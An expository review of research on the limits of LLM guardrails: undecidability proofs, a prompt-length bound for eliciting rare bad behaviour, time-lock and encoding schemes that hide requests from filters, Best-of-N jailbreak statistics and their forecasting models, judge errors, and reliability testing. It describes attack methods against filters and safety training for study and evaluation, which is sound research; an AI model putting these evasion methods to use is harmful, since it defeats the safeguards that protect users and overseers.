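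Vassilev correctly adds that a policy contains far fewer rules than there are possible adversarial prompts, but this does not help the argument, because one rule can cover any number of prompts. People have read too much into Chaitin's theorem before. Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* gives counterexamples to the usual view that the number c measures the strength of a theory, so treating c as a measure of the quality of a set of guardrails would be equally unwise.

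Vassilev's paper describes many ways in which ambiguous language has defeated real guardrails. Those examples would support NIST's call for continuous monitoring just as well without the theorem.

### Policies that no program can decide

A theorem about guardrails must connect what cannot be proved or computed with what the policy forbids. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) does this using decidability. A question is *decidable* if some program finishes and gives the right yes-or-no answer for every input. For example, whether a number is prime is a decidable question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop running, is undecidable.

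Amer and colleagues define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict of block or pass. They call a guard *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A guard can trivially be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. Their main theorem is that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

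If some program decides the policy, an exact guard exists, because the guard can run that program and follow its answer. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, a program can use it to decide the policy for any text. The program runs the model on one prompt and seed after another until the model produces that text, which must eventually happen because the model can produce every text. It then gives the guard the text and the prompt that produced it, and the guard returns the correct answer. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have an exact guard.

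Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could list them and reverse those verdicts, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A sound guard errs only by blocking permitted texts, so it must block infinitely many of them.

How much this matters depends on which policies are undecidable. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on false statements of arithmetic is not. Gödel's theorem does apply to guardrails in that case, because the policy concerns mathematical truth. A ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is also undecidable. For any program, it is possible to build a second one that silently runs the first and deletes the user's files if the first finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops, so a guard that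 could always tell whether a program is harmful would solve the halting problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper was written in November 2026. Test runs of up to a million steps show nothing wrong with it. Anyone who watches a harmful program for long enough will see it do harm, but no amount of watching can prove that a program that has behaved well so far will continue to do so.

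Policies about what people do with a text are harder to fit into this framework. Amer and colleagues prove that a ban on messages that lead their recipient to a harmful action is undecidable, but only for a recipient who carries out every program exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They note that this result is not about persuasion. Nobody has specified exactly which texts a ban on "instructions for making a weapon" covers, so the theorem cannot yet show whether an exact guard for it is possible.

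The assumption that a model can produce every text is nearly true for a decoder that does not truncate. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so such a decoder can produce any text up to its length limit. But the limit also makes the number of possible outputs finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be an exact guard. Nobody could compile that list in practice, because there are far too many outputs, even short ones. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no general method can construct the exact guard for every length limit. They do not conclude that the guard for a particular system must be hard or impossible to find.

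Auditors face a related limit. If a policy forbids infinitely many texts and the model can produce every text, no single algorithm can determine from the code of every possible guard whether that guard is sound. This holds even if the policy is just a list of banned words. Engineers can still prove that a particular guard is sound, especially if they design it with the proof in mind.

Making a guard random does not overcome undecidability. If a policy is undecidable, any guard that tosses coins and always finishes is wrong with a probability of at least one half on some output. Otherwise, a program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and return the more likely verdict. That program would always be right, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. In the worst case, then, no guard does better than ignoring the text and tossing a single coin, which is wrong exactly half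 the time on every output. But a good guard may be far more accurate than a coin toss on nearly all other outputs.

Amer and colleagues stress that their theorems set no minimum on a guard's average error. Even if infinitely many outputs are possible in ordinary use, a finite set of them accounts for all but, say, one in a million of the total probability. A guard could store the correct verdict for each text in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than once in a million uses. It would still be wrong about infinitely many texts, but these would rarely come up. If the policy is undecidable, no single procedure can build this guard for every finite set, because such a procedure could be used to decide the policy for any text. The guard still exists, though, which shows that infinitely many errors do not imply a high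 error rate.

A guard's low average error in ordinary use is weak evidence of how it will perform against attackers, who choose what to ask for. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from an attacker, times the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, times the smallest loss that such an output causes. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds 20% of the time and causes at least £50,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least £10 per use, however accurate the guard is for everyone else. The theorem does not supply these numbers, so they have to be estimated. The formula also applies to decidable policies.

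### Bringing back a rare behaviour with a longer prompt

The theorems so far cover whether an output is possible, without considering how likely it is. Wolf and colleagues prove a theorem about output probabilities that applies to the model itself rather than to a separate guard. It gives an upper limit on the prompt length needed to bring back a behaviour that training has made rare.

They assume that every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

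P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The model is like an actor who plays a villain with probability α and a decent character otherwise, and who then stays in that role. The bad component's average score must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. The two components must also remain distinguishable, meaning that in text drawn from the bad component, the logarithm of the ratio between a new sentence's probability under P₋ and its probability under P₊ must average more than some positive number β.

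Given these assumptions, for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The logarithms are natural ones. The proof rests on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is in its bad role are

(α / (1 − α)) · (P₋(s) / P₊(s))

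Each sentence that is typical of the villain multiplies these odds by about e^β. If β is 2, the factor is about 7.4, and seven such sentences turn odds of one in a million into slightly better than even. With an ε of 0.1, the formula gives nine sentences for an α of one in a million and 16 for an α of one in a trillion. The attacker therefore needs only about seven more sentences if training makes the bad component a million times rarer.

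Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but do not rule out the attack. Developers often place fixed instructions before the user's text, and Wolf and colleagues show that the prompt an attacker needs then grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies make the good component more likely again, so the attacker has to write more in total. If the developer generates n responses and shows only the best-behaved one, this adds log(n)/β to the formula for the prompt's length. With 100 responses and a β of 2, the increase is a little over two sentences.

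Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, an open model with safety training. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly, by being disagreeable or hostile to immigration, and used the copy to generate their prompts. About three sentences were enough to make the original model behave much like the copy, roughly as the formula predicted. A fixed instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. Both behaviours are attitudes, which a model can pick up from a few examples, so the experiment does not establish that the same method would make a model produce technical instructions for a weapon.

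One measurement by Wolf and colleagues suggests that safety training may partly offset its own benefit. The estimated β was five times higher in a model after safety training than before it. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which helps the attacker. If training cut α from 1% to one in 100 million but raised β from 1 to 5, the main term of the formula, log(1/α)/β, would fall from 4.6 sentences to 3.7, making the much rarer behaviour slightly easier to reach. They leave this as an open question because their evidence is only preliminary.

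The theorem's most important assumption is that the model has a bad component that stays bad from one sentence to the next. The usual summary, that any behaviour with a positive probability has a prompt that triggers it, omits this assumption. A model that gave a forbidden answer to 1% of requests, whatever the prompt, would have no such component, so the theorem would not apply to it. No prompt could make the forbidden answer more likely, so an attacker would do better to repeat the request than to reword it.

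The assumption is plausible for some behaviours, because models respond to their prompts and many successful jailbreaks ask the model to play a character. But Wolf and colleagues calculate the odds as though the model had written the prompt itself, whereas developers train chat models to treat the user's words differently from the model's own. The assumption that the bad component stays bad is also less plausible for a model trained to recover after a bad start. Such training may therefore protect a model better than the formula suggests, even if α stays above zero.

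### Hidden messages and weaker filters

A developer who accepts that the model will sometimes comply can still add a separate filter. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters that judge meaning face a problem even when outputs are short. Their first argument, like the later one by Amer and colleagues, starts from the undecidability of what programs do. They accept that this does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory, but their other theorem does cover outputs of limited length.

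Suppose a filter permits text A and forbids text B. A user can ask the model to write in a reversible code in which A stands for B. The model outputs A, and the user decodes it as B. If the policy forbids any text from which this user can recover forbidden content, the filter has to block A too. The filter has no information about which codes the user has, so the same reasoning applies to every permitted text, and the filter must block everything or nothing.

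This argument has a weakness, because the code may contain the secret. If the user's codebook already has B written next to A, the user had B before the model replied and has learned only which entry to look up. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker usually could not fit a code to the permitted texts in advance and would need a general method such as encryption. Encrypted text normally looks like gibberish, so a filter could block anything unreadable, though this would inconvenience people with legitimate uses for such text. A stricter service could allow only inputs or outputs from an approved list, which Glukhov and colleagues consider safer but much less useful.

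They also describe an attack that no filter for single outputs can stop. A user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them afterwards. Their example is extortion software whose individual functions are all ordinary. Even an exact guard would pass each function, because the policy permits it. Amer and colleagues leave such combinations out of their analysis.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt, which a filter that blocks gibberish would not stop. The proof requires the filter to accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source, which excludes a filter that blocks everything. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model. Developers usually want this, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive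 and would raise the question of who checks the filter.

The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. In a toy version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut by dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeping the remainder of 4, and calculating 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, the two primes are so large that only the person who chose them can use the shortcut. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, which extra computers cannot speed up.

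In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The attacker then runs a language model with these digits in place of the random numbers it normally uses to choose tokens, which produces an ordinary prompt, such as a question about gardening. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. To tell this prompt from an innocent one, a filter would have to distinguish the digits from random ones, which takes nearly as much work as solving the puzzle.

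This proves that some models defeat every fast prompt filter, but not that any model in use does. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for hidden requests, whereas an ordinary model would answer the question about gardening. They accept that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem is most relevant when a company does not trust the model it is filtering, for instance because someone may have tampered with it. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a further theorem extends the result to every filter whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, including filters slower than the model. Another theorem covers some filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

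Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filtering outputs, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. They are concerned with harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain clients. In the proof, however, an output counts as harmful because it contains a hidden message that would take impractically long to extract. No human reader could extract it either, so the proof has little bearing on recipes or malicious code, which are dangerous because a reader can readily use them.

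Their general conclusion is that no filter outside a model can make it safe. That goes further than the theorems, which show that an outside filter cannot be relied on for every possible model. A filter may still work well on a model that wasn't built to defeat it.

### Existence, cost and frequency

These theorems address different questions: whether a failure exists, how much work it takes to find or prevent it, and how often it happens. The table leaves out Vassilev's theorem, which does not prove that any prompt gets past a guardrail.

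| Setting | Does a failure exist? | What does it cost? | How often does it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable policy, outputs of any length | Yes, infinitely many errors for every guard | No result | No minimum average rate |
| Model with a lasting bad component | Yes | The attacker needs a prompt whose length grows with log(1/α) | No result for ordinary prompts |
| Reversible code unknown to the filter | Yes, unless the filter blocks everything | No result | No result |
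| Model built to read hidden requests, with a faster filter | Yes | Little for the attacker, but the filter needs nearly as much computation as the model | No result for ordinary prompts |

An existence theorem can show that a guardrail can be bypassed without showing how easily. A guardrail is secure in practice if only one prompt in 10³⁰ gets past it and attackers have no better method than guessing, but not if an attacker can find a weakness in an afternoon. Vassilev tells NIST that the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. That is a sensible aim, but the proof doesn't address cost, and Vassilev points out that it doesn't give attackers a method for finding exploits.

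Pérez-Acle separates the question of whether a gatekeeper can always be right from the question of how much computation it needs. If a rule covers only the first million steps of a program, a gatekeeper can decide every case correctly by running the program for a million steps. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program. If one were, a programmer could write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted, all within the million steps, making the prediction wrong.

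To measure how often the difficulty arises, Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to contradict the gatekeeper. The difficulty was "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs rarely caused it, but a programmer who knows how the gatekeeper works can write one that does.

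## Statistical models of repeated attack attempts

None of these theorems gives the number of attempts an attacker needs. Researchers estimate it with statistical models, which fit a curve to the results of a few attempts and extend it to many more. The models start from a simple formula. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

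1 − (1 − p)^N

A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance within 100 attempts.

Studies usually test many forbidden requests and report the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, which is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@N can't be calculated by putting the average success rate into the formula, because it also depends on how success rates vary between requests. If every request succeeds 1% of the time, ASR@100 is 63%. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is the same, but ASR@100 is only 1%, because further attempts don't make any more requests succeed. Differences between requests always make ASR@N lower than the value calculated from the average.

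A tester who has stored M responses to a request, k of them successful, can calculate the chance that a random N of them include at least one success:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. If one of 100 stored responses is a success, a random sample of ten includes it 10% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this figure describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differ, which requires some randomness in the prompts, the model or its defences. The formula also cannot cover more attempts than there are stored responses, so estimating the chance of success over 10,000 attempts from 100 responses per request requires a statistical model.

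### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known data on repeated attempts come from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack makes random changes to the letters and capitals of a forbidden request, sends it, and repeats this with new changes until the model complies or the attempts run out. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied at least once with 78% of the requests and GPT-4o with 89%. When they sent each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6%. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on half of the requests to GPT-4o and cost $9.

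Most of the effect came from changing the wording. With 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same request repeated unchanged, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes random sampling, lowered the final success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, but the attack still worked on every model. Chance also mattered, since Hughes and colleagues got a harmful response only about 30% of the time when they sent the successful prompts again at temperature 1.

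The success rates rose along a regular curve, which they described with a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the type of input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. In a power law through those two points, b is about 0.28, and the success rate is 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack worked best.

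Developers have since replaced these models, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. Later research has focused on the shape of the curve, because developers could use it to estimate the result of a long attack from a short test.

### Where a power law can come from

The power law was puzzling because the chance that every attempt on a single request fails shrinks by the same factor with each extra attempt. This exponential decay is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that failure rates for individual requests in the Best-of-N data decayed exponentially, and showed how the average across requests could still follow a power law.

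After N attempts, an attacker has probably succeeded on any request whose per-attempt success rate is well above 1/N, and probably failed on any whose rate is well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with a success rate below 1/N. If the share below 1/N shrinks as a power of 1/N, the unbroken share does too. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the unbroken share follows a power law only if the success rates near zero are distributed this way.

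Llama 3 8B did not fit the power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, which left no group of very resistant requests to slow the curve.

### The SABER model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density at a success rate θ is proportional to

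θ^(α − 1) · (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

A request with success rate θ survives one attempt with probability 1 − θ. Among the requests that survive, the density therefore gains one more factor of (1 − θ), which is the same as adding 1 to β. After j failed attempts, the remaining requests follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + j, and the next attempt fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). Multiplying these probabilities for the first N attempts gives the share still unbroken:

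1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to non-whole numbers. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so the unbroken share falls roughly as N^(−α).

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average success rate of 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, for a single attempt. The table compares their model with the simple formula, which applies that average rate to every request.

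| Attempts per request | Every request at 9% | Beta distribution with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% |

The curve flattens because the easy requests break early. The first attempt succeeds 9% of the time, but after 100 failed attempts on a request, the next succeeds only about 0.4% of the time. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts the share of unbroken requests by a factor of about 2.5 (10^0.4).

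A higher α means that fewer requests have success rates near zero, so the attack reaches a given target sooner. With β at 4, an attacker needs about 6,600 attempts per request to break 95% of requests if α is 0.4, but only about 160 if α is 0.8. Feng and colleagues state at one point that a small α means rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.

The test of SABER covered all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, with 10,000 attempts per request for each combination. SABER used 100 of those attempts per request to predict ASR@1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points on average. It predicts too few successes because it treats any request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable. In one case the true figure was 88.0%,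 SABER predicted 88.9% and the simpler method predicted 65.4%.

The same experiments showed that the more effective of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. One attack used a model trained to write text that makes a target model comply when added to a request. The other, Best-of-N, made random letter changes to the request. In the distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted for GPT-4.1-mini, the trained attack succeeds on 27% of single attempts and the random changes on 15%. But the random changes were ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, against 75% for the trained attack. A test that allowed one attempt per request would have ranked the trained attack higher, even though the random changes were more effective for an attacker willing to make many attempts.

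### Why the tail decides the forecast

SABER's accuracy at 1,000 attempts is good evidence for forecasts at about that number of attempts, but weaker evidence for forecasts at much larger numbers. A request that has failed 100 times might have a success rate of one in 1,000, one in a million or zero, and the test results look almost the same in each case. For much larger numbers of attempts, the forecast depends on an assumption about how many requests of each kind there are.

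In the Beta example, 26% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts. The table shows what happens to them under three assumptions.

| Assumption about the unbroken requests | Unbroken after 1,000 | Unbroken after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the Beta distribution | 11% | 4% |
| Each succeeds once in 1,000 attempts | 11% | 0.001% |
| None can be broken | 26% | 26% |

The first two assumptions give the same forecast at 1,000 attempts, so a test of that length could not distinguish between them. At 10,000 attempts, their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

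Feng and colleagues found that the Beta distribution passed their tests of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. Some of the others had too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. They also describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests can never succeed, so that ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. Without this extension, the model implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on every request. This follows from the choice of distribution, whatever the data show.

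### The dispute over the power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed exponent. Biroli separates the number of different wordings (N) from the number of responses sampled for each wording (M), which other studies combine. The difference matters because a poor wording stays poor however often an attacker resends it. Suppose half of all wordings succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings once each has a 63% chance of success, but one who picks a single wording and sends it 100 times has a 43% chance.

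The model borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers. Each request has a fixed barrier, each wording adds a random one, and the chance of success falls exponentially with their total height:

p = exp(−(barrier of the request) − (barrier of the wording) / T)

The heights of the requests' barriers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). As a result, the requests' average success rates are approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer values extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does, so the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls faster than any power law as attempts increase.

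Biroli's measurements are consistent with this. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 wordings to 0.63 at 300 and 0.89 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, a tenfold increase in wordings roughly halves the share of requests still unbroken, while an exponent of 0.89 cuts it by a factor of nearly eight. A power law fitted to the early attempts would therefore overestimate how many requests remain unbroken later and make the model look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues also report that SABER's remaining errors are more often underestimates of the attacker's success.

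Biroli then fitted the competing models to results from up to 100 wordings per request and compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 wordings. Biroli's model forecast the share of requests left unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2 on average for each of the two Qwen models tested, while the Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. With two stricter sets of labels, Biroli's model also did better than the Beta model on requests left out of the fit.

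The comparison is strong evidence against a constant exponent for these models, but the forecast required three times as many responses as the run it predicted. Biroli sampled each of the 100 wordings 300 times, for a total of 30,000 responses per request. Most of the experiments also added random noise directly to the model's internal numerical representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker cannot do. A check on one model that used altered letters supported the same general form, though with different fitted values. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the exponent drifts in the same way on the largest commercial systems.

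Halder and colleagues had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decay. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. In a set of 400, the hardest request eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining chance of failure, and the curve then shows that request's exponential decay. Biroli found that the change came later in larger sets, which supports this explanation. Developers who extend such a curve would be forecasting the behaviour of one request in their test set.

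### How the judge changes the result

A judge can mistake a failed attack for a successful one, and repeated attempts give it more chances to do so. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, then with 50 attempts per request it will report at least one success on 39.5% of requests, even if the attack never works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that researchers should test a judge on the whole procedure rather than on single responses.

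They also measured how much judges can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. They sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, without changing the wording. A judge that looked only for common refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100% across the requests. A classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each response was gave 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some responses that contained no refusal were incoherent.

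The gap was even wider for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, it succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to the phrase search and 2.7% according to the language model. It ranked first of eight attacks under one judge and last under another. Many of the responses just translated the request back into English.

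Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number of attempts. One attack, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. The other, which repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds. With five responses for the story attack and one search of up to five rounds for the rewriting attack, the rates were 66% and 16%. The second comparison also changed the structure of the search, so the number of attempts may not explain all of the difference. Neither comparison used the same total amount of computation for both attacks.

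Judging errors distort measured success rates most for the hardest requests. An easy request produces many real successes, so a few false ones hardly affect its rate. For a request with almost no real successes, the measured rate may be little more than the judge's error rate. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand and found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge, the model Granite Guardian, were harmful, after weighting for how common each kind of response was. For the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 responses that only this judge had flagged were harmful. By this judge's labels, the attack eventually succeeded on all 400 requests against the smaller Qwen model. When Biroli required a second judge to agree, 39 requests still had no successes after 10,000 wordings.

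Biroli's model still gave the better forecasts when the stricter labels replaced the original ones, so the evidence for a drifting exponent does not depend on one unreliable judge. The predicted success rates still vary with the judge, and a forecast may closely match a later test because the same judge made the same mistakes in both.

Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged response by hand, which removed false successes. This created a smaller problem because their search stopped at the first flagged response. If that response turned out to be harmless, they counted the request as unbroken, although further attempts might have succeeded. They think this explains why some of their curves levelled off at high N.

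### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

A developer may also want to know whether any of the millions of different requests that users send will produce a dangerous response. This depends on the most vulnerable requests, not the resistant ones that slow down a repeated attack. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

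Statistical models of repeated attack attempts estimate each test request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The estimate is useful even if no response in the test was harmful, because a request with a probability of one in 10,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion. These methods often calculate the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the language model's token probabilities, which avoids sampling thousands of responses to see it once.

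The forecast uses the ten highest probabilities in the test. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such requests are. Extending the line predicts the highest probability among a larger number of requests. For example, if the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, the logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60.

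Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and versions of them that had only been pre-trained. Their forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 requests, made from 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. An alternative that fitted a curve to all the requests, instead of only the ten worst, was too low 72% of the time, which supports modelling the tail directly.

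With an error of a factor of ten, a forecast of one in 460 could mean a true value as high as one in 46 or as low as one in 4,600. With only ten data points, the forecast also depends heavily on which requests were in the test. It may still be enough to warn a developer that a failure absent from a small test is likely to appear at scale. The method assumes that requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution, and that the people making them do not adapt.

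### A fixed attack repeated at random

All these models describe an attacker who repeats the same method at random and learns nothing from the results. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters are specific to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these changes. Biroli excludes attacks that revise each prompt based on earlier responses.

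A single change of method can make a forecast obsolete. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request, each with random changes, to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then put a long series of invented exchanges, in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, before each request. Alone, this succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, but combined with the random changes it reached 74% after 274 attempts. A curve that perfectly predicted the original attack's results would still have overestimated the number of attempts the combined attack needed by a factor of more than 20. An adaptive attacker can make many such changes during a single attack.

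## What a test without failures can prove

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but does not show that the rate is zero. The limit depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a clean test is unlikely, so a tester who gets one can reject every value of p that would have made it very surprising. By convention, this usually means a chance below 5%. The highest value of p that the tester cannot reject satisfies

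(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. On a service with a million uses a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, or one failure a day, takes about three million trials without a failure.

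The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) extends the calculation to tests with some failures. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. If the judge detects only half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures show only that the true rate is below 0.2%.

A confidence of 95% means the method gives a wrong limit at most one time in 20. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test without a failure. If a company tests 20 such systems, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result, and it would be wrong to present that result as if it came from a single test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) corrects for this when choosing the instructions for a language model that screens requests, by dividing the permitted chance of error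 by the number of candidate instructions. With 100 candidates and a total permitted chance of 5%, each candidate has to pass at 99.95% confidence. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 7.6, so the test needs about two and a half times as many examples.

### How much testing very high reliability needs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the common requirement that catastrophic failures in civil aircraft occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

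They calculate what a tester with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period t is as long as the failure-free test period t₀, the probability of no failure in that period is one half. For an even chance of another billion hours without a failure, the test must already have run without one for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

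A tester who starts with a stronger belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but the belief needs a justification. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system should have an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but there is time to test it for only 1,000. The tester essentially has to believe that the system meets the goal before testing starts. Engineers in other fields can often justify such confidence by overbuilding, since a bridge that holds twice the expected load will also hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning depends on continuity, which software normally lacks. A slightly different input to a program, or to a language model, can produce a completely different result.

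Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time. In tests of one command-and-control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

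Three million trials are more feasible for a chatbot than for an aircraft because a developer can run many copies of a model at once, though the trials may still be expensive. Deciding which three million prompts to use is harder.

### Why the limit does not cover an attacker

The rule of three requires the tester to draw inputs the way they will arise in use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. An attacker creates a new environment by looking for inputs that make the model fail.

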